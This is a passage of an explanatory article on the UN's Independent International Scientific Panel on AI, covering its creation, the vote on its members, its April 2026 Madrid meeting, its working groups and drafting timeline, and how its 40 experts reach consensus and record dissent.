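# The UN scientific panel on AI and its first in-person meeting in Madrid, April 2026

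## How the UN's scientific panel on AI was created

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a United Nations body of 40 experts who assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and report on it once a year. The panel covers only civilian AI. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created the panel on 26 August 2025 and appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The members serve until 11 February 2029 in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They first met in person in April 2026, at Spain's Congress of Deputies in Madrid.

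### The proposal

The plan for the panel came from a temporary group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries. On 19 September 2024 they published seven proposals, the first of which was for an international scientific panel. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) summarises all seven.

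The United Nations published the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that day. The report argued that governments lacked reliable information about AI. Fundamental research had shifted to private companies, partly because the computing it needs costs so much. Policymakers had trouble telling hype from reality, and their confusion benefited the large AI companies. In addition, 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent AI governance initiatives that states had recently started outside the UN. A UN panel could collect and explain research for all governments, without necessarily doing any of its own.

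The Advisory Body pointed to precedents, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, but advised against copying any of them directly. It suggested 30 to 50 members, some nominated by states and others self-nominated. They would write an annual report, a quarterly research digest and extra reports when new risks emerged. Its second proposal was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments and others could discuss the panel's findings.

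Three days later, on 22 September 2024, member states committed themselves to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. They promised a multidisciplinary panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a paragraph that ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces. They put off deciding how many experts would sit on the panel and who would pick them.

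### The negotiation and Resolution 79/325

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, appointed two ambassadors, Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica, to settle those details, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). As co-facilitators, they drafted a text, heard objections and revised it. For Spain, this was also an early step towards the larger part in AI governance that its government now claims. Consultations began on 17 January 2025. The United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* lists a first full draft on 19 March, five readings of that draft, and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

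The method for choosing the experts changed between drafts. The March draft had two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, published by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40. By May the co-facilitators had added a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the Assembly. It would elect the ten members of an appointment committee from states' nominees, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The final text replaced both arrangements with a single panel of 40. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members.

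The redrafting reflected a disagreement about who should control the panel. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, found that many Western states wanted an independent process based on merit, while many governments of the Global South stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. Under the resulting compromise, the Secretary-General must choose members for their expertise, with "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate, and governments have the final say on the list. The United States used that say in February 2026.

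Two other changes narrowed the project. In June the co-facilitators explicitly limited it to non-military AI, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records as new. The June draft also anticipated that a General Assembly resolution on AI governance would follow the first two Dialogues, and this proved contentious. In July the co-facilitators replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration, and in August they replaced the declaration with consultations on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls the August change the most significant difference between the last published revision and the adopted text. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) had sent out that revision with a letter on 17 July, under a silence procedure, which meant it would stand as agreed unless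 a state objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a different version almost six weeks later, so the July text evidently did not have everyone's agreement.

The General Assembly adopted the result as Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, on 26 August 2025. The UN's voting record lists it as "Adopted without vote".

The number 193, which often comes up in this history, is the number of states in the Assembly. Sánchez told the Madrid meeting that 193 states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), the Spanish government's account of the speech. The UN's press service likewise described the August resolution as a pledge by a "193-member body". The Assembly adopted the resolution that created the panel by consensus,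 without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that consensus means no state asked for a vote. A government can have reservations about a resolution, and even state them aloud, and still let it pass. About 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus.

At the same meeting in August, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives the count as 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The American delegation did not ask for a vote on the AI panel.

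States agreed to a more limited role for the panel than the Advisory Body had proposed. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires one summary report a year, allows shorter thematic briefs if the members think them necessary, and drops the proposed quarterly digests. Reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out recommendations. The co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no UN employee may serve. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest and, once appointed, keep the disclosure up to date. The Assembly provided no new money. The UN supports the panel "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.

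The panel may not continue in its present form. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027, well before the first members' term ends.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the panel's main audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue meets yearly for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda covers safety, human rights, open-source models, the compatibility of national rules, and the lack of computing capacity and skills in developing countries. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. At its launch on 25 September 2025, Guterres told delegates that every country would now "have a seat at the table of AI", as quoted by CSIS.

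Each year the panel presents its report at the Dialogue as evidence for the discussion, so that a government with no AI research institute starts from the same assessment as one with many. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary of the discussion. After the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, that year's co-chairs will consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance and pass the result to the review of the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats therefore decide what to take from the panel's findings before those findings can reach negotiations between states.

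El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel had been working for only four months by then, and it brought a preliminary report instead of a full annual one.

### Selection and the vote of February 2026

The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The UN announced that its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reviewed the candidates. On 4 February 2026, Guterres put forward 40 names.

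Eight days later the General Assembly took up the list, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote, objecting that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

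Ukraine's representative supported the panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who holds a management post at a large state-owned bank. This objection was unrelated to the American complaint. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one person could only accept all 40, refuse all 40 or abstain. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

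When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the panel had legally existed for almost six months. Some accounts treat this vote as the panel's founding because it drew far more attention than the quiet adoption in August. IE University, which received the members in Madrid, wrote that the Assembly "founded" the panel in February, and Newsday reported that the Assembly had voted to "approve" it. The United States had allowed the panel to be created without a vote in August 2025. On 24 September, the day before the launch of the Global Dialogue, it told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI, as CSIS reported, and in February 2026 it voted against the appointments.

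### The members

The 40 members come from 37 countries; China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most that the rules allow. There are 19 women and 21 men. Sorting the nationalities in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by the UN's five regional groups gives this distribution:

| Regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
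| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Western group has fewer than 30 states but almost twice as many panel members as Africa, which has 54 states. Still, the panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, which is a wide spread for a field in which a few countries dominate research.

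The members' nationalities also don't fully show where they work. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia both teach at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, although only two are American. Four of the eight African members have posts at universities in Europe or North America. This doesn't break the rules, because the resolution asked for geographical balance and set its limit by nationality and affiliation, not by country of residence.

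Most members are professors, and most of the professors are computer scientists. The exceptions include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna; Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who studies children's rights online; and Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist who works on radiation in space. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Leslie Teo, who leads development of a language model for Southeast Asia, was once chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

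A smaller group works in business. Four members work at large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov, to whom Ukraine objected, is a managing director at Sberbank. Román Orús, the Spanish member, co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models.

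### The first meeting

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026, less than three weeks after their appointment. Guterres told them they were "in a race against time" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Within a few months, they had to agree on working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment for the Geneva Dialogue.

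At that meeting the members also elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and is co-president of LawZero. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Her field is the integrity of public information rather than AI research, and the panel's many computer scientists have less expertise in it.

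Seven weeks later, the panel gathered in Madrid for what the United Nations describes as its first in-person meeting. La Moncloa called it the panel's "first meeting", but the members had already met online. By then they had co-chairs and a July deadline, but the 40 members still had to work out how to write a report together.

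## What happened in Madrid and the work plan that came out of it

The panel's first in-person meeting opened on Wednesday 22 April 2026 with a public ceremony in the Spanish parliament. The members then worked in private on their first report. They also had dinner with academics at IE University during their stay. The panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes the meeting as a three-day plenary, while other accounts give two days. If it lasted three days from the opening, it would have ended on Friday 24 April.

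The public record covers the ceremony well but includes very little about the working sessions. The panel does not appear to have published an agenda, minutes or a list of the members who attended. Most public information about the sessions comes from co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who took part in them and described them to the General Assembly on 19 June. His account is in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated transcript that misspells several names and may contain other errors.

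### The public opening

The ceremony took place in the Constitutional Room of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's parliament. The Speaker, Francina Armengol, hosted it, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez gave an address. António Guterres joined by video link. Foreign minister José Manuel Albares and digital transformation minister Óscar López also attended. This list comes from La Moncloa, whose account quotes Sánchez at length but includes nothing that Armengol or Guterres said.

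Sánchez spoke after several other people and referred to their remarks in his speech, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (Sánchez, 2026). He recalled that "María", almost certainly the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, had described social media as a "failed state". Armengol had given historical examples of technical progress that also did harm. A representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela had mentioned the European Union's small share of the world's computing capacity for AI. This speaker was probably a guest, because the panel's only Spanish member, Román Orús, works at Multiverse Computing. The audience also watched a video about Spanish programmes that use AI to improve people's lives.

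Sánchez thought parliament was a fitting place for the meeting because legislatures and governments would have to work with companies and scientists on AI. He regretted that the event would probably not lead the television news. He attacked the concentration of AI in a few companies from one country, which he called "silent colonialism". He was speaking for the host government, and Bengio did not mention the speech when he reported the meeting's results to the General Assembly.

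### The dinner at IE University

The dinner took place at IE Tower, the Madrid high-rise of the private IE University. The university described it as a working dinner held "on the margins" of the panel's meeting, but did not give the date or say how many panel members came. Its rector, Manuel Muñiz, welcomed the guests. Faculty members then asked the panel about AI risk assessment, public trust, innovation and the long-term effects on society.

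Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, thanked the university and said the panel's work benefited from this kind of exchange. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and the dinner was one occasion to do so. But the panel had no regular procedure for this, and two months later Bengio was still describing one as something it might set up. The university's account gives no indication that the members decided anything about their report that evening.

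### What the members settled

Shortly before the meeting, the panel had not settled what its first report would cover. For *Putting humans at the centre*, an article for the UN's news service, Lennon and Mohamed (2026) interviewed panel member Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. El-Assady wanted the panel to consider which decisions need human expertise and which people can safely automate. She also wanted AI models to cover more languages and cultures, and favoured a "public digital infrastructure" that would give everyone the resources to develop AI. The article presented ideas like these as examples of what the report might include.

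Bengio said the Madrid meeting led to "crucial discussions" about the structure and scope of the report, and to a new editorial group. He said all the members had contributed to the structure, but he did not say what they agreed in Madrid and what they changed afterwards. The finished report therefore shows the outcome of those discussions, but not how much the members had settled by the end of the meeting.

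The report has four parts. The first takes three pages to define AI, explain how it differs from earlier technologies and argue for an independent assessment. The second presents the main evidence in 13 pages, under eight headings. These include the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the rise of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The third part has 18 pages, with a chapter for each of the seven working groups. The last two pages cover gaps in the evidence, the limits of the mandate and the panel's plans. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had organised the report around questions people are asking rather than by academic convention. They wrote it mainly for governments but wanted the public to be able to read it too.

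The members had less freedom over the scope, because Resolution 79/325 had already excluded military uses of AI. Within the civilian field, they chose to concentrate on general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots, and gave less space to systems built for a single purpose. They also limited the report to some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Bengio explained that the scientific literature contains far more than governments need, so the members had looked for the findings that matter for policy decisions. According to Ressa, they argued about how much attention to give to risks and opportunities, and members from the Global South had a strong voice in favour of the opportunities.

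The editorial group was a more practical result. Bengio called it an "agile group" and said the idea came out of informal conversations in Madrid. It had at least one volunteer from each working group, so at least seven members. It met every week, and any other panel member could join. The group made editorial decisions that could not wait, helped the working groups communicate, and looked for tasks that nobody had taken on.

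The report's structure helps explain why the panel needed such a group. Each chapter in the third part clearly belonged to one working group, but the eight sections in the second part involved several. The section on AI agents, for example, bears on the science of AI, employment and security. Bengio did not say who drafted these sections, but whoever did needed material from several groups, and somebody had to decide what to keep.

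In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one of them rejected a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. They settled on a sign-off at the end of drafting, when each member could accept the report or have a disagreement recorded. Bengio said the question came up in Madrid, but did not say whether the members agreed on the procedure there or later.

### The seven working groups

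The working groups probably existed before the Madrid meeting. The panel had none when its members first met online on 3 March. Bengio did not say when they were created, but he left them out when he listed what Madrid had produced. He also described the editorial group as "another" subgroup, made up of volunteers from the working groups, so the working groups must have existed by the time the editorial group was complete. They were most likely formed in the seven weeks between 3 March and 22 April. Some governments may not have known about them until June, when China's representative, after Bengio's briefing, was "glad to learn" that the panel had divided into seven groups.

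The panel as a whole chose the themes, looking for the policy questions that most urgently needed cooperation between states:

1. AI science, including recent advances and where the technology may go next
2. Applications of AI in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic implications, including labour, productivity and development
4. Security, systems and environmental implications
5. Human rights, information and democracy
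6. Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability, including the building of capacity

The list is broad, but governments soon found subjects it did not mention. At the June briefing, the United Arab Emirates' representative asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities and whether the second group had looked at humanitarian work. Such subjects had no group of their own, so their coverage depended on members raising them in one of the seven groups.

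Members ranked the groups by preference and chose the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. If each member joined only one, the average group had fewer than six people, which is small for a subject as broad as the economic effects of AI or one that combines security with the environment.

Each group had a facilitator, who volunteered for the job. Facilitators kept the work on schedule, made sure drafts circulated and raised problems at the full panel's weekly meeting. They had no extra say in their group's decisions, and another member often presented its work. Bengio did not name the facilitators or the members of each group, and the report lists all 40 experts together as its authors, so outside readers cannot tell who wrote which chapter.

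The members unanimously agreed that anyone on the panel could read any working group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow how it made decisions. Bengio said this was to prevent the groups from working in isolation or covering the same ground. It also let members follow two subjects they cared about, although attending both groups took more time. Most members had two or three meetings a week: one with their working group, one with the whole panel and, for those involved, one with the editorial group. Ressa said all the members had spent far more time on the panel than they expected.

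The members also had help from UN staff. The preliminary report names three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft it. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the UN human rights office, without describing what they did. At the June briefing, the United Kingdom asked how the panel divided the drafting between members and non-members, and whether it would publish its methodology. Ressa replied in general terms that drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording or add evidence. Neither co-chair said whether a methodology would follow. The published report has two short paragraphs on how the panel produced it.

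The report's bibliography has 386 entries, but several works appear more than once. A 2025 paper on machine translation in healthcare is listed three times, and a well-known 2023 experiment on AI and writing productivity is listed twice. Most likely, the groups compiled their own references and nobody had time to merge the lists completely, which suggests that the editorial group had to assemble the final text in a hurry. The duplicates do not affect the findings.

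### The drafting calendar

The panel had 120 days between its first meeting and the publication of its report. When the members met in Madrid, 70 days remained.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The members meet online and elect their co-chairs | 0 |
| 22 April | The Madrid meeting opens | 50 |
| 19 June | The co-chairs brief the General Assembly | 108 |
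| 1 July | The panel publishes its preliminary report | 120 |
| 6 July | The Global Dialogue opens in Geneva | 125 |

The count starts from the online meeting. Counting from the members' appointment on 12 February would add 19 days. Either way, the panel had less time to write the report than the 170 days the UN took to choose its members. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* shows Guterres attending the online meeting in New York.

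The members had at most 58 of the 70 days after the Madrid opening for drafting, because they had already signed off on the report by 19 June, when Bengio spoke to the General Assembly. Nobody had asked to have a disagreement recorded. The report cites an Associated Press story dated 1 June, so the text was still changing at the beginning of June, and the members must have finished it and signed it off within the next 18 days. Ressa told governments that the panel had "roughly a month" to argue everything out. She did not say which month, but the dates point to the second half of May and the first half of June.

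In its report, the panel counted more than 60 virtual meetings. This is a lot for 40 people with other jobs, but fewer than weekly meetings over the whole period would have produced. Seven working groups and a plenary, all meeting every week, would reach 60 meetings in less than eight weeks. Either the weekly routine began fairly late or the total leaves out some group meetings. A start after the Madrid meeting would fit the total well, since the June briefing came about eight weeks later.

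The panel also saved time by drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate expert assessment of AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio also chairs. Ressa told the British representative that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis and cited it. The members had to look elsewhere for evidence on subjects outside the report's main concerns, such as the effect of AI on farming or on smaller languages.

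### Why the first report was preliminary

The dates of the Global Dialogue in July were fixed, so postponing the members' deadline would have left the governments in Geneva with no scientific assessment to discuss. Bengio said it had been clear "from the beginning" that the first report could not be comprehensive. The members therefore decided to call it a preliminary assessment and produce the first full annual report in 2027.

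The date of that decision is not public. The UN evidently expected an annual report at first, since its answers to common questions still list the panel's "inaugural annual report" as the milestone for July 2026. IE University's account of the Madrid dinner mentions only "a first output" due in July. This would fit a decision made in Madrid, where the members discussed the scope of the report, but they could also have made it earlier. At the June briefing, the representative of the Holy See still used the old name after Bengio had explained the change, saying that the panel would present its "first annual report" in Geneva.

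One reason to wait for a full report was the lack of outside review. The panel described its preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which was still to come. The members had a few weeks to draft the report, which left little chance to send chapters to other specialists and revise them in response. Calling the report preliminary also allowed them to publish on subjects where they knew the evidence was incomplete. They promised to update it during the year and listed areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs.

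Publishing a shorter report on time also had a drawback for governments. South Korea's representative had asked the panel to share the text before the Dialogue so that delegations could prepare. The panel released it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The executive summary is available in all six official UN languages, but the panel's *Preliminary Report* page has the full text only in English and French.

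The second Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027, according to the same page, so the members will have about ten months between their first report and the next, more than twice as long as they had in 2026. The United Nations (2026) described the 2027 publication as the panel's "first comprehensive report", and Bengio called it the first annual report.

In the meantime, the panel plans to publish thematic briefs. Ressa said that the members had discussed briefs on AI and the environment, on child safety, and on whether existing ways of governing AI work. They had also considered AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. At the June briefing, the European Union proposed its own list, which also covered the environment and children but added education, labour markets and cybersecurity, among other subjects. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks from governments.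 The members will have to divide their time between the briefs and the annual report, and the published plan does not give an order or dates for the briefs.

### Bengio's verdict and the cost of the meeting

Bengio told the General Assembly that the Madrid meeting had been "an unequivocal success". In his view, it came when the members had to agree quickly, and its spirit of cooperation set the tone for the drafting that followed. Ressa said that the 40 members had hardly known one another and had never worked together, which helps explain why meeting in person might have mattered. She also admitted to moments of "hair-tearing frustration" during the process as a whole.

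These are the judgements of two people who led the work, and Bengio had a further reason to praise the meeting, since he immediately went on to call more retreats "vital" and ask governments to keep paying for them. No outside observer seems to have published an account of the closed sessions. The editorial group formed in Madrid kept meeting every week and the panel delivered its report on time, which supports part of what he said. It is harder to know how much of this depended on meeting in person, because the members had elected their co-chairs online, had probably formed their working groups online, and did most of their drafting between video calls.

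The public record does not show exactly who paid for the Madrid meeting. The General Assembly provided no new money, so the panel needs donors. In the preliminary report, the panel's secretariat thanks four for money or help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation linked to the founder of eBay. The secretariat does not say how much each gave or which meetings they supported.

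Spain is the most likely source of much of the support. Its parliament provided the room for the opening, and its digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), said Spain voluntarily contributed €3 million in 2025 to the UN's recent AI governance initiatives, meaning the creation of the panel and the Global Dialogue. Spain made that contribution before the panel had any members, and the ministry did not mention the Madrid meeting. Neither Spain nor the UN appears to have published the cost of the members' flights and hotels.

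## How forty experts agree and record dissent

The panel seeks consensus, prints what a large enough majority accepts, and lets no single member stop the report. If 40 people are deciding on one sentence, unanimity means that all 40 support it, and a majority means that at least 21 do. Consensus means that they keep talking until nobody objects strongly enough to block the sentence, so members who dislike it may still let it pass. A veto is one member's power to keep the sentence out, whatever the other 39 think. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, and consensus can too if the group refuses to go ahead over an objection.

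The panel mixes these approaches. Its members agreed unanimously to open all drafts and meetings to one another. Bengio told the General Assembly that they looked for consensus on the content of the report, which sometimes meant keeping to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. He did not give a number, so it is unclear whether 21 members would have been enough or whether the panel expected closer to 35.

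In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the result as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The slip seems to come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the panel. That report uses the same phrase in a nearly identical disclaimer. The Advisory Body called its own agreement a "majority consensus", and the panel changed "majority" to "broad". Because the disclaimer is mostly standard wording, it is weak evidence of how the 40 members reached agreement.

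### The sign-off

In Madrid, the members had asked whether one objector could hold up the whole report, and the sign-off was their answer. As Bengio described it, each member had time to read the finished text and give a "go/no-go". Anyone who said no could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but the report would still come out, because no one could veto what most of the panel thought.

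Bengio did not say whether the statement would name the member or give reasons, or whether someone could reject one finding and accept the rest.

The rule also affects the bargaining before the sign-off. Without a veto, a member can't force the others to cut a sentence and can at most disagree in public. That is still a threat, because a new panel trying to show that scientists from rival countries can work together would not want a dissenting note in its first report, but the other members can choose to accept the dissent and keep the sentence.

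Bengio said in June that no one had used the option, and the published report indeed contains no dissenting statement. Its closing pages have only the references, a description of the panel, and the lists of donors and staff. The report also does not mention the sign-off, so readers who missed Bengio's briefing would not know that members had been offered a way to dissent.

The lack of dissent is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the disclaimer let members sign without endorsing every point. A member who rejected one or two findings had little reason to ask for a separate note. Bengio also said that the members had "managed to negotiate", but the published text does not show whether they settled disputes by persuading objectors or by softening or removing the disputed sentences.

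Ressa told governments that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a formulation, and that this dissent "stays visible". It may well have been visible to other members, but the public has seen no drafts or comments. The disagreement readers can see is among the researchers whom the panel cites. In a passage on AI and elections, for example, the members note that some experts blame recent incidents on AI-enabled interference and others contest this.

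### A hypothetical sentence

The following example uses the steps the co-chairs described and two real studies the panel cites, but the sentence and the argument about it are made up.

Suppose the working group on the economy drafts the sentence "AI is reducing employment among young workers." The group bases this on Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found that employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

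1. The group circulates its draft. A member of another group reads it and objects that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark.
2. The economists add "in the United States". The objector replies that something other than AI might explain the American figures. The group's facilitator takes the dispute to the weekly meeting of the full panel, where most members want to keep the sentence.
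3. The same claim appears in another part of the report, and the deadline is close. The editorial group suggests giving the American and Danish results side by side, without a general statement about young workers. Most members accept this.
4. At the sign-off, the objector still thinks that the American result gets too much weight. The objector can accept the report and rely on the disclaimer, or ask for a statement of disagreement at the end. The passage appears either way.

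The real report does give the two results side by side. Nobody outside the panel knows whether the members argued about this.

They also took the difference between the countries as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. An economist could dispute that, because the American figure is for people in their early twenties while the Danish study covered workers of all ages, so some of the difference may come from whom the researchers studied. The report does not record any panel member raising this point.

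### How the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report do it

Governments have the final say over the Summary for Policymakers, the part of an IPCC report that most people read. Scientists write the long assessment, which the 195 member governments accept as a whole without editing. The governments approve the summary line by line, with the scientists in the room to resist changes that contradict their chapters. IPCC rules call for consensus but allow a government's differing view to be recorded if consensus is impossible, so formally no state can veto a report. In practice, a few determined delegations can delay a sentence for hours. The meeting that approved the IPCC's synthesis report in March 2023 ended two days late.

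Governments that approve the IPCC's findings are committed to them and cannot easily dismiss them later as the opinion of some scientists. In 2021, for example, member governments approved a sentence stating that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. But governments can also remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, they cut figures that sorted emissions by countries' income level from the summary on mitigation, although the figures stayed in the underlying report.

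The chair and the writers are in charge of the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report. The chair, Bengio, had the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Advisers, mostly nominated by governments, commented on drafts. If they could not agree, Bengio decided, and those who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

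Those rules formally covered only the two versions of the first report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, describes a similar division of labour. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content. According to Bengio, the United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, which was still published.

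This arrangement is fast and makes clear who is responsible for the text. It also depends heavily on trust in one person. Governments that only advised on a report can ignore it more easily than those that approved it.

The panel falls between the two. It has no single author with the final say, and the United Nations does not review or approve its findings. This helped the panel publish within four months and kept governments from editing the text, but no government has agreed to any of it. Bengio has less formal power on the panel than he had over the first safety report because, by his account of the sign-off, the co-chairs have no casting vote.

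While states were still negotiating, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a design closer to the IPCC's, in which a council of 40 governments would review the experts' annual report. The council could add dissenting footnotes, or amend the wording with the support of two-thirds of its members, or 27 governments. If consensus failed, the same majority could approve the final text. The proposal was meant to win political support. Its two-thirds rule would have stopped a single state from blocking the report, but would also have let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding.

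The IPCC also rates many of its findings by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts, so readers can tell a solid result from a disputed one. The AI panel could adopt this practice without involving governments, but it attached no such ratings to its findings. Its "broad consensus" covers the whole report, so readers cannot tell which sentences nearly everyone supported and which had only just enough support.

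### Is the report "the floor of our concern"?

Ressa told the General Assembly in June that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She repeated this at the launch on 1 July and called the content "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript of the press conference. She reasoned that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

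A floor differs from a centre, however. Suppose the 40 members were ranked from least to most worried about AI. If each had a veto, the report could express no more concern than the least worried member would accept, making it a floor. If a majority decides, the text can settle near the middle, and up to 19 members may be less worried than the report they signed. Bengio's account and the disclaimer both suggest the second case. A text that no member has to endorse in full is hard to reconcile with "the minimum we all agree on".

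Ressa may still be right about the general direction. If the members negotiated until almost everyone was satisfied, as the unused dissent option suggests, the most worried members probably gave up more than the least worried. To check this, outsiders would need to know what each member thought before the drafting began, which the panel has not published.

The members wrote in the report that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The word "may" makes the sentence much easier to sign, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and someone who thinks it is barely possible can both accept it. But a government learns little from the sentence about how many members hold either view.

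The same process would also weaken claims about AI's benefits. Members who expect AI to transform farming or medicine also had to convince sceptical colleagues, so the report could just as well understate the panel's hopes as its concerns, though Ressa mentioned only the concerns.

The claim holds up well in one narrower sense. The members themselves described tests of how well AI systems do AI research as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the systems had improved since the results were published. But this is due to the age of the results, and would also be true of a report by a single author.

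### Caution in climate assessments

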